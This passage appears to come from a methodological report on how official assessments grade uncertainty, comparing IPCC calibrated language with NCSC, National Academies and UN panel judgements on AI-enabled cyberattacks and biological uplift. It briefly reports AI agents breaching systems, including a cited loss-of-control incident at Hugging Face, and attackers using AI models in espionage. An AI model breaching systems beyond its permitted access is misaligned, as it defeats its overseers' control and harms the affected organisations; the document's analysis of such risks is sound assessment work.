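A more serious worry for risk management is that authors may leave out possible disasters because they know too little about them. In the Fourth Assessment Report, they excluded rapid changes in the flow of the polar ice sheets. *Uncertainty* points out that they noted the exclusion, but a city planning its flood defences needs to know the worst plausible rise in sea level as well as the middle of the range.

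An outcome can matter most even when the evidence for it is weak. Suppose there is good evidence that a city faces a 70% chance of £1 billion in flood damage. Scientists also think there is roughly a 5% chance of £20 billion in damage from a collapsing ice sheet, but they have little evidence for that figure. The expected losses are £0.7 billion and £1 billion, so a report that mentioned only the well-supported risk would leave out the larger one.

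Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage IPCC authors to describe the extremes of a distribution as well as its centre. They point out that authors who try to avoid false alarms will emphasise different information from those who try to avoid missing a real danger. They also recommend grading a cause and its effects separately. For example, authors might have low confidence that an ice sheet will collapse this century, but very high confidence that low-lying coasts would flood if it did. A planner can use the judgement about flooding even when confidence in a collapse is low.

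But under the note, authors should also reserve low and very low confidence findings for "areas of major concern" and explain why they present them. This keeps trivial speculation out of the summary, but it may discourage authors from raising a danger that they can't yet document. Lacombe and colleagues left "very low confidence" out of their collection because the Sixth Assessment Report contained almost no such statements. They would be rare if IPCC authors followed the note, so their rarity doesn't prove that the authors neglected severe risks.

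*The Use of Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) reports that the IPCC has also increasingly used methods for making decisions when people cannot agree on the probabilities. These include storylines, which describe how a sequence of events might unfold, and a category for high-impact, low-likelihood outcomes. These methods let authors describe a danger without claiming to know how probable it is, but they also make the system more complicated.

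### Bargaining over the wording

Governments approve each IPCC summary for policymakers line by line, usually by consensus. Delegates can therefore use the rules on uncertainty to challenge a sentence they dislike. *Uncertainty* gives several examples from the two-week online meeting in 2021 that approved Working Group I's summary.

Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally" in the statement that people had warmed the climate. India argued that confidence in human influence varied between the atmosphere, ocean and land. The group's co-chair replied that the statement was a fact, and the authors agreed. The delegates kept the strong wording but replaced "climate system" with "atmosphere, ocean, and land". Saudi Arabia also opposed replacing "main" with "dominant" because "dominant" wasn't one of the IPCC's calibrated terms.

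Germany, by contrast, asked why it was only "virtually certain", and not a fact, that the land surface would continue to warm more than the ocean surface. The authors explained that natural variability could temporarily mask warming in the near term, or if global warming stayed low.

*Uncertainty* treats Saudi Arabia's repeated demands for calibrated or quantified statements as a way to slow the meeting and cast doubt on findings. The rules made these objections easier to raise, but they also gave the authors a principled way to answer them, as the exchange with Germany shows. Without agreed definitions, governments could still have argued about "dominant" and "main", and it would have been harder to tell who was right.

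Janzwood found that authors anticipate these arguments before the meeting and may leave a finding out of the summary to avoid them. One author he interviewed called having to assign a confidence level to a statement for the summary a "reality check". Leaving findings out can improve a summary if the claims are weak, but it can also remove well-supported claims that would take too long to defend. Published review comments and responses don't fully reveal these omissions, because reviewers don't have to comment on a sentence that was never in the draft.

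## How other official assessments of AI misuse grade their claims

British intelligence analysts also attach fixed probabilities to words, and they have applied their scale to AI misuse. The First Key Update (Bengio et al.) took the phrase "almost certainly" from *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025 by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the UK's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. The US National Academies and a new UN panel have assessed some of the same risks without such a scale.

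### The UK's probability yardstick

The NCSC uses a "probability yardstick" from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the office that sets standards for UK intelligence analysts. The examples below are from the 2025 assessment, which doesn't use "highly unlikely".

| Term | Probability | What the NCSC applied it to |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Everyone having access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 |
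| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | – |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Critical systems becoming more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Open-source models making it easier to build similar models and tools |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | AI increasing the volume and impact of intrusions up to 2027 |
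| Almost certain | 95–100% | Attackers already using AI to improve their existing methods |

The NCSC's ranges have gaps between them, so an analyst who puts the chance at 78% has to choose between "likely" and "highly likely". They also don't overlap, whereas the IPCC's "likely" covers 66% to 100%. An outcome with a 97% chance therefore counts as "likely" on the IPCC's scale but not on the NCSC's. A 60% chance is "likely" only on the NCSC's scale, because it falls below the IPCC's 66% minimum.

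"Unlikely" is the easiest term to misread. The IPCC can use it for a 1% chance, but on the yardstick it means at least 25%. The NCSC was therefore warning of a one in four to one in three chance of fully automated advanced attacks by 2027, which is high enough to prepare for. Its next sentence obscures this by stating without qualification that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop".

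It can also be unclear how much of a sentence a grade covers. In its first key judgement, the NCSC writes that AI will almost certainly make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient, "leading to an increase in frequency and intensity of cyber threats". Readers could easily apply "almost certainly" to the increase as well. But in the body of the assessment, the NCSC calls an increase in volume and impact only "highly likely". The lower grade makes sense, because better tools don't automatically produce more attacks. If there were a 97% chance that AI improves the tools, and a 90% chance that better tools lead to more attacks, the chance of both would be

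0.97 × 0.90 ≈ 87%

which is "highly likely" on the yardstick.

In January 2024, the NCSC had said that the volume and impact of attacks would almost certainly increase within two years. The later assessment covers a different period and concentrates on intrusions, so the change in wording doesn't necessarily mean the NCSC had become less worried. Readers can spot the change because the terms are defined, but the NCSC doesn't explain it.

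Five of the six key judgements in the 2025 assessment contain "almost certainly". Some deserve that grade mainly because they are such modest claims. For example, the judgement that insufficient cyber security will almost certainly give capable attackers more opportunity to misuse AI could hardly be false. The InterAcademy Council had already criticised the IPCC for expressing high confidence in statements that are hard to refute.

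The yardstick measures only probability, and the assessment has no separate ratings for confidence or evidence, unlike the IPCC's reports. The NCSC does warn that "technical surprise is likely", which on the yardstick means a 55–75% chance of a development the NCSC has not foreseen.

### Judgements based on secret evidence

The NCSC draws on classified intelligence as well as industry knowledge, academic work and public material. An agency that has intercepted attackers' messages may know that they use AI, while an outsider could only infer it from their malware. Such intelligence can justify a firmer grade than the public evidence supports.

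The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check the reasoning, because the assessment has no list of references and the NCSC doesn't indicate which judgements depend on secret material. A judgement marked "almost certainly" might rest on an intercepted message or on an AI developer's threat report that the reader has already counted as evidence. Bengio and colleagues repeated the NCSC's forecast, so their readers can't check the reasoning behind it either.

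Outsiders can still compare forecasts with what happens. If the NCSC's grades are accurate, 16 to 18 of every 20 outcomes it calls highly likely should occur. Checking this requires knowing whether each outcome occurred, and the NCSC doesn't say how to measure "more effective and efficient". Its forecast about fully automated attacks is easier to check, although it doesn't define "advanced". AISI's simulated attacks and the breaches by AI agents being tested make such an attack look more probable now than it did in May 2025. If one happens by 2027, that alone won't prove the NCSC wrong, because it gave the event up to a 35% chance.

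### Biological design at the National Academies

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, their assessment of AI and biological threats, in March 2025. The Department of Defense had requested the report and helped to pay for it.

The National Academies asked the study committee about AI tools for biological design and the data used to train them, especially where these could contribute to an epidemic or pandemic. These are specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which was trained on about 200,000 known protein structures to predict a protein's structure from its sequence. The uplift trials tested chatbots, so the committee was mostly addressing a different question, and its conclusions neither confirm nor contradict the 2026 Report's view that the evidence of uplift is mixed.

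*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* divided the problem by the complexity of what someone might design. It concluded that existing tools could design simple structures such as individual molecules, including toxins. The tools were of limited use for making an existing virus more dangerous, partly because they could not accurately predict how a pathogen causes disease. None could design an entirely new, self-replicating virus. A summary figure in the report describes these results as "capability uplift and limitations". "Uplift" here means what the tools add to biological design, not a measured improvement in people's performance.

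The committee marked certainty with ordinary words such as "limited" and "at present", and explained what could change its conclusions. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a blog post about the fifth chapter, reports that the committee treats biological data as the leading indicator of new AI capabilities. Good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. A large new dataset on what makes viruses spread would give governments an early sign that the committee's conclusion about viruses might soon change.

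The committee's policy advice follows the same logic. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), from the same series of posts, explains that the committee preferred "if-then" measures to blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks. From an if-then condition, a government can learn what to watch for, which it can't learn from a probability, but not how soon to expect it.

The committee's "at present" refers to March 2025, and the gap it described has since narrowed. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University announced that AI models had designed working genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers used a well-known bacteriophage as a template, so the models did not design the genomes from nothing.

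The National Academies intended the 2025 report to be used with their 2018 study *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*, which sets out a framework of risk factors. Assessors using this framework consider how easy a technology is to use, how well the product would work as a weapon, what skills and resources an attacker would need, and how far defenders could limit the harm. This helps prevent the common mistake of treating a powerful design tool as a finished weapon.

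### The UN panel's first publications

The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026. Bengio is one of the Panel's two chairs. By the end of September 2026, the Panel had published a preliminary report and a brief on one incident. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (UN Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) has no scale for confidence or likelihood and no rule for weighing evidence from industry. Its closest equivalent to a grade is a list of subjects on which the Panel "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including the malicious use of biological and chemical technologies by people who don't work for a state. Military uses are outside the Panel's mandate.

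The entry on biology is less cautious than its place on that list suggests. The Panel says studies show AI is "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and deploying engineered biological agents, but cites none at that point. It then says the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. "Suggest" would have fitted the evidence better than "show", because Hong and colleagues had reported five months earlier that novices with AI did no better than those without it on the main measure of their laboratory trial.

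The Panel warns that the companies under evaluation largely design the safety tests themselves, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. But its account of AI's dangerous cyber capabilities relies mainly on evidence from Anthropic and from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The Panel reports that Firefox went from 20–30 security fixes a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026, after Mozilla started using advanced models to look for flaws. Mozilla had to repair the flaws, so it could check that they were real. This is good evidence that AI can find such flaws, though it doesn't show how many of them attackers would have found. The Panel calls the rise a "1,000% surge", but its own figures imply an increase of at least 1,310%, because 423 is 14.1 times 30.

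Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel calls developers' self-assessment a weakness, then relies on it without explaining how the Panel corrects for this. The criticism is fair for the passage on cyber capabilities. They also apply it to the estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles every few months, but it is weaker there because METR, a non-profit, produced much of the evidence.

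Some of the Panel's references would also benefit from a traceable account. The Panel cites Anthropic's espionage case in a passage on the dangers of open-source models, although the attackers used Claude, a closed model. It also lists the 2026 Report twice under different numbers, so anyone counting its sources would count that one twice.

Tucker and colleagues also complain that the Panel smooths over disagreement. Its mandate includes documenting disagreements among scientists, but its report presents a "broad consensus" that members don't have to endorse on every point. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish its method and use calibrated language to express its confidence. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating a panel, so their criticism isn't hostile to the idea of one. The Panel had only three months between its first meeting and the report, and it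 plans to consult outside experts more widely.

The UN Scientific Panel on AI's September brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), examines the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, so it is about loss of control rather than misuse. It separates what the incident shows from what might happen later. The Panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also doesn't treat its uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

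### Similar conclusions in different terms

All three bodies that have assessed cyberattacks agree that attackers use AI, but they express this differently. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence as strong, the NCSC gives a probability, calling it almost certain that attackers already use AI, and the UN Scientific Panel on AI states as fact that criminals "have been documented" using it. A policymaker could act on any of these statements in the same way. The NCSC also expects AI to improve existing methods of attack rather than create new ones, which matches the 2026 Report.

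The 2026 Report calls AI's effect on the scale and severity of attacks uncertain, while the NCSC thinks it highly likely that AI will increase their volume and impact. An official can accept both judgements, because the Report was assessing whether anyone had demonstrated an effect by December 2025, and the NCSC was forecasting.

The NCSC and the 2026 Report were both sceptical about fully autonomous attacks, but the NCSC's "unlikely" has held up better than the Report's "cannot yet" because "unlikely" allowed for rapid progress.

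The 2026 Report by Bengio and colleagues finds substantial uncertainty about the overall risk from biological weapons, and the UN Panel agrees that the extent of this risk is poorly understood. The Panel's agreement adds little independent support, because the Panel cites the Report and Bengio leads both projects. The NCSC's agreement on cyberattacks is stronger support, because the NCSC published first and had its own intelligence.

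The four bodies also differ in what they let readers check:

| Body | Evidence admitted | Scale | Reviewers | Published reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report (2026) | Public research and industry sources, with an asterisk for industry | None; ordinary words | Academic advisers, a panel nominated by governments and international organisations, civil society and industry | Full text with references |
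| NCSC | Classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic and public sources | Seven defined ranges of probability | Experts in government, industry and partner countries contribute; no public review | Short explanations without references |
| National Academies | Mainly published research on biological tools and data | None; ordinary words, with conditions to watch for | Independent experts, before publication | Full report with references |
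| UN Scientific Panel on AI | Public research and industry sources, with no special rule for industry | None; a list of subjects without confident conclusions | The Panel's own members; wider consultation to follow | Full text with references, but no published method for weighing evidence |

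## Applying a confidence scale to four claims about AI misuse

No official body that assesses AI misuse has graded its claims by the IPCC's procedure. The grades below only illustrate how that could work, and no official body has endorsed them. A real IPCC team would have several authors, who could well reach different grades.

The four claims concern capability, observed use, increased harm and uplift, respectively, and the evidence runs to late 2026. Each claim has to be worded before it is graded, because Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors against findings so general that they lose their meaning. For example, "AI models contain some dangerous biological information" would get the highest grade but give a policymaker almost no information.

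| Claim | Evidence | Independence of sources | Agreement | Confidence | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models match experts on written tests of biology relevant to weapons | Robust | Medium | High | High | Not needed |
| Attackers use AI in real operations | Robust | High | High | Very high, or a statement of fact | Not needed |
| AI has increased the number or severity of cyberattacks | Limited | Medium | Medium | No level | None |
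| Current models materially help novices towards a biological weapon | Limited | Medium | Low | No level | None |

This table rates independence separately, which the IPCC doesn't do. "High" means separate data from bodies with different interests, and "medium" means separate data from bodies that share interests or authors. "Low" would mean that most of the evidence came from one body. The agreement ratings are judgements based on published work, since nobody seems to have surveyed experts on these exact claims.

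### Test scores in biology

The claim about test scores covers only biology because, as Bengio and colleagues note, evaluators have paid less attention to chemical risks. The best-known evidence is that o3 outscored 94% of experts on the virology test. Zhang's study of novices adds a broader comparison. Four of its eight problem sets had scores from experts, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. Models working alone often scored higher than the novices with AI.

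The scoring is objective, but the comparison with experts is less reliable. The experts in Zhang's study had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI or ask a colleague. A specialist with a whole day and a colleague to ask might do much better. A few participants also found questions from two of the eight sets published in full online, so models may have seen them during training.

The sources overlap too. SecureBio helped create the virology test, and several SecureBio researchers co-authored Zhang's study. Much of the remaining evidence comes from AI developers' tests of their own models.

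Agreement is high because sceptics mostly dispute what the scores mean for weapons, not the scores themselves. Robust evidence and high agreement would allow "very high confidence", but "high" seems fairer because the experts worked under time limits. A likelihood would add nothing, because researchers have already run the tests and the result, "three of four", is more informative than "likely".

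Another careful grader might call the evidence medium, because so few groups write the tests, and assign medium confidence. A new test could settle the disagreement if its questions had never been online and the experts had unlimited time. If models still matched the experts, confidence could rise to very high. If the experts scored much higher, the claim would have to cover only experts working under a time limit.

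### Attackers' use of AI

Google, Anthropic and other companies that monitor different parts of the problem have reported evidence that attackers use AI. Bengio and colleagues also cite underground marketplaces that sell ready-made AI tools and AI-generated ransomware. The companies share a commercial interest, but the NCSC, a government agency with its own intelligence, considers it almost certain that attackers use AI.

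Many of the individual reports are hard for outsiders to check. This matters less than it might seem, because the claim is true if even one of the cases is real. Suppose a sceptic thinks that each of five independent cases has a 50% chance of being wrong. The chance that all five are wrong is

0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

so even the sceptic should be about 97% sure that attackers have used AI.

The evidence is probably strong enough for the IPCC's rules to allow a statement of fact. A stricter grader might prefer "very high confidence", because the public can't see the companies' records or the NCSC's intelligence. A policymaker would do the same thing in either case.

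One new study would hardly affect this grade, because it would have to discredit several organisations' records at once. It could affect the grade of a narrower claim much more, such as a claim about the share of attacks that involve AI. The public evidence for any such figure is poor.

### Whether AI has increased cyberattacks

"AI has increased the number or severity of cyberattacks" is two claims, and a team would do better to grade them separately. Both compare the actual world with one in which attackers and defenders had no AI.

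Bengio and colleagues quote one company's figures for 2025, in which ransomware and other destructive attacks rose by 87% and attempts to steal login details rose by 23%. A different source reports that ransomware attacks on industrial organisations also rose by 87%. The two 87% figures don't confirm each other, because the sources counted different things. Neither source had a comparison group, so the evidence is limited no matter how many attacks they counted.

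Agreement is medium because the NCSC forecast in both 2024 and 2025 that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks, while Bengio and colleagues call the overall effect uncertain.

With limited evidence and medium agreement, a confidence level is optional. If an assessment's authors think the effect could go either way, Mastrandrea and colleagues tell them to give no level and to describe the evidence for each direction. AI makes phishing cheaper and helps attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws sooner, which should increase attacks. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first, which should reduce attacks. Authors who think either effect could be larger would therefore give the claim no confidence level.

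Another grader could reply that the direction of the effect is clear at least for phishing. Attackers use models to write convincing messages, and an understood mechanism counts as evidence under the IPCC's procedure. This grader might have medium confidence that AI has increased the number of phishing attempts, but still assign no confidence level for the severity of hacking. Neither grader has made a mistake, and a policymaker can see where they disagree.

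One good study could improve the evidence on this claim more than on the other three. An insurer that had used the same definitions for years could compare losses from attacks that AI makes easier with losses from attacks that it hardly affects. A clear difference could raise the evidence to medium and justify a confidence level for the first time. If there were no difference, the team might instead have medium confidence that AI has so far had little effect on insured losses.

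### Novices and biological weapons

The claim about biological weapons is the hardest to grade, partly because "current", "materially" and "towards" are vague. The main evidence comes from three studies. AI did not help novices complete the core tasks in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, but it improved written work in Zhang's study and Anthropic's planning trial.

The laboratory trial was carefully run. Four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI to help them study, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. The trial's weaknesses are that completion rates were low and that it tested the claim only indirectly. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk.

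Zhang's study found a much larger effect with a weaker design. Ten people without a scientific background did the written and multiple-choice problems, switching between working with and without AI in a fixed pattern instead of at random. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did the longer computing tasks, usually one each.

Both studies have some ties to interested organisations. Two funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, had representatives on the advisory board that authorised publication of the laboratory trial, though the researchers had registered their main outcome in advance. Zhang's co-authors came mainly from SecureBio and the AI company Scale AI.

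Experts disagree about how far a lack of practical skill would stop a novice, so agreement is low. The evidence for the whole claim is limited because no published study measures progress towards an actual weapon, and the laboratory trial tested models from 2025. The grade therefore consists of only those two ratings.

A grader who counts a better plan as progress "towards" a weapon could reasonably disagree. On that reading, the written studies bear directly on the claim and agree with one another, so medium confidence is defensible. A grader who wants to see success in a laboratory will give more weight to the trial. Both graders accept the same data but interpret the claim differently.

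As a partial remedy, Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest grading a cause and its effects separately. A team could have medium confidence that AI improves novices' answers and plans and low confidence that this improvement carries over to laboratory work, without assigning a confidence level for work on a weapon.

The word "materially" is just as problematic. Hong and colleagues estimated an 85.5% probability that AI improves success on a typical laboratory task of this kind. If we assume that the logarithm of the ratio follows a bell curve, we can also use their 95% interval for the ratio, 0.74 to 2.62, to roughly calculate the probability of larger effects.

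| Meaning of "materially" | Approximate probability | IPCC term |
|---|---|---|
| Any improvement | 86% | Likely |
| Success at least 1.5 times as common | 41% | About as likely as not |
| Success at least twice as common | 13% | Unlikely |

One trial can therefore support three different likelihood terms, depending on the meaning of a word that nobody has defined. None belongs in an official assessment, because authors should have at least high confidence before giving a likelihood. In addition, the figures are for harmless tasks and models from mid-2025.

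Asking experts for a number would not reliably solve this problem. Subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, respectively.

Repeating the study with 2026 models and about 640 people could change the grade. If AI doubled the completion rate, a team could have medium confidence that it helps novices in the laboratory. If AI made no difference, that would be good evidence against a doubling, but only until developers released better models.

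### Objections to grading claims about AI

The most obvious objection is that AI develops quickly. The IPCC's cycle lasts about seven years, whereas the 2026 Report's statement that AI "cannot yet" carry out cyberattacks autonomously was out of date within two months. Assessors could partly address this by dating each grade and naming the models it covers, for example "low confidence; models from mid-2025; evidence to February 2026". The date matters more for the claim about novices than for the claim that attackers use AI.

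Dating a grade lets readers see that it is old, but not what the new grade should be. It would help if a report's writers also listed in advance the events that would make them reconsider a grade. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, study a similar problem for developers. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In one of their examples, the developer must update this argument within five days of detecting a new kind of cyberattack. An international report can't be revised that quickly, but its writers could have listed "a model completes a simulated network attack" as one of these events and issued a short notice when it happened.

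A lack of independent studies is easier to handle. A separate mark for independence, like the one in the table above, stops a grade from rising just because many publications repeat one source. Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign would be marked "low" for independence however many news outlets printed it. The drawback is the work of tracing each claim back to its original data.

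The problem of secrecy is harder to solve. IPCC authors must explain their reasoning in the chapter, which they can't do if it rests on an intelligence report that readers aren't allowed to see. Assessors could publish two grades, one for the public evidence and one that includes classified material. Readers would then know how much they were taking on trust, though an agency might refuse because the gap between the grades could reveal something about the classified material. Outside reviewers with security clearance would also help. Barrett and colleagues would call scientific agreement high only if the assessors had different incentives, and an agency that reviews its own secret evidence doesn't meet that standard.

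Attackers, unlike the climate, can also adapt to what is published about them. If a report describes how investigators recognise AI-written malware, criminals can read it and change their methods. This hardly affects a grade for something that has already happened, but it makes past attacks a poor guide to the probability of future ones. Assessors can add a deadline and a condition to a forecast, such as "by 2028, if attackers keep their access to leading models", but they still can't foresee every response. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts tend to underestimate the uncertainty that comes from not fully understanding a system, and a system that includes intelligent opponents is especially hard to understand. Assessors of AI misuse should therefore give likelihoods for future events much more sparingly than climate scientists do.

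The last objection is that a label makes a rough judgement look like a measurement. This is a strong argument against precise probabilities. Barrett and colleagues took a small piece of a safety case with seven parts, all of which had to hold, and asked how sure a developer would need to be of each part to have 95% confidence in the whole. If the parts are independent and equally certain, then

p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.993

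The developer would need 99.3% confidence in every part, which Barrett and colleagues think would be extremely difficult to achieve for any of them.

The result also depends on how the probabilities are combined. If a developer were 90% sure of each of the seven parts, multiplying the probabilities would give 48% confidence in the whole argument. A more cautious method adds up the seven 10% doubts to get 70%, which leaves 30% confidence. Under both methods, adding another uncertain part lowers the number, even when it makes the argument more thorough.

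The objection is weaker against the IPCC's procedure, because its confidence levels are qualitative and authors can choose not to assign one. Two of the four claims here have neither a confidence level nor a likelihood.

Withholding a grade is also risky, because a claim without one may be left out of the summary, as findings with very low confidence largely are in IPCC reports. Leaving out biological weapons for this reason would be a mistake, because a weapon that could kill thousands of people is a major concern.

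### What readers do with undefined words

The opposite worry is that readers will assign their own probabilities to undefined terms. How much this matters depends on the claim. When Bengio and colleagues write that there is "strong evidence" that attackers use AI, almost all readers will understand that this is close to certain, so a definition would add little.

Their statement that the effect on the scale and severity of attacks "remains uncertain" is much more open to interpretation. One official might take it to mean a 50% chance, another that AI probably has increased attacks but nobody has proved it, and a third that there is nothing to worry about yet. Readers also have to guess what "mixed" evidence on biological weapons means. Undefined words therefore mislead readers most where the evidence is weakest, which is also where numbers are hardest to justify.

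The IPCC's terms solve only part of this problem. An official who reads "limited evidence, medium agreement" may still need a probability to decide how much to spend, and will have to supply one. But the number is then clearly the official's own assumption, and the official can check whether the decision would differ between 20% and 80%.

### Three alternatives

Medical reviewers who use GRADE rate their certainty about an effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies usually start at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for each weakness they find. They can raise it for observational studies in some cases, for example if a larger dose has a larger effect. Hong and colleagues looked for a similar pattern, but participants who used AI more were not significantly more likely to complete the cell culture task.

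GRADE would work quite well for the claim about novices, because researchers can run randomised trials and the main weaknesses of the evidence are on GRADE's checklist. It would work badly for the claim that attackers use AI, which is the best established of the four. Nobody will run a trial of that claim, so a reviewer who applied the rules mechanically would start by rating the evidence "low".

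Risk researchers have another approach, which *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) recommends for tests of AI hiring tools. The assessor gives a probability, which can be a range, and rates the knowledge behind it as strong, moderate or weak. For example, instead of claiming that a model has a 40% chance of producing false information, an assessor could put the chance between 25% and 50%. That is between the chance of two heads in two coin tosses and the chance of heads in one toss.

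Wilson and colleagues stress that the rating for strength of knowledge does not measure the quality of the assessment. Excellent work based on very little data can still produce weak knowledge. That would fairly describe the laboratory trial, which was rigorous but provides little evidence about weapons.

Unlike an IPCC author, an assessor using this method can give a probability even when knowledge is weak. This is useful for possible catastrophes, which officials have to plan for even when the evidence is poor. But people may remember a probability of "25–50%" and forget that the knowledge behind it was rated "weak". Wilson and colleagues report some consensus among researchers that pairing probabilities with ratings of the strength of knowledge is more informative and trustworthy than pairing them with other kinds of uncertainty judgement, but they describe the best way to communicate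 risk as an open question.

Barrett and colleagues propose a third option, a chart for executives who have to decide whether to release an AI system. It has separate ratings for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, scientific agreement and, if possible, a numerical level of confidence. They took the idea from Janzwood's study of the IPCC's language. They designed the chart for the claim that a system doesn't pose an unacceptable cyber risk, but it can also be used for the claim that current models materially help novices towards a biological weapon:

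| Factor | Illustrative rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of evidence | Medium | One rigorous but small laboratory trial, and several studies of written work |
| Quality of argument | Weak | Nobody knows how far success with harmless tasks carries over to a weapon |
| Scientific agreement | Low | Experts disagree about how much practical skill a novice would need |
| Numerical confidence | None | "Materially" has no agreed threshold |

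The evidence gets a better rating here than in the IPCC-style grade because the chart separates the quality of the studies from the inference from them to the claim. The studies are reasonably good, but the inference is weak because it assumes that someone who can produce a harmless virus in a well-stocked laboratory could also obtain dangerous materials, set up a laboratory and combine all the stages into one project. Hong and colleagues tested none of this.

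The separation matters in practice because an official who saw only "limited evidence, low agreement" might pay for a larger trial of the same kind, which would improve the evidence but leave the argument as weak as before. Strengthening the argument would require research on how well people's results on harmless tasks predict what they could do with dangerous ones.
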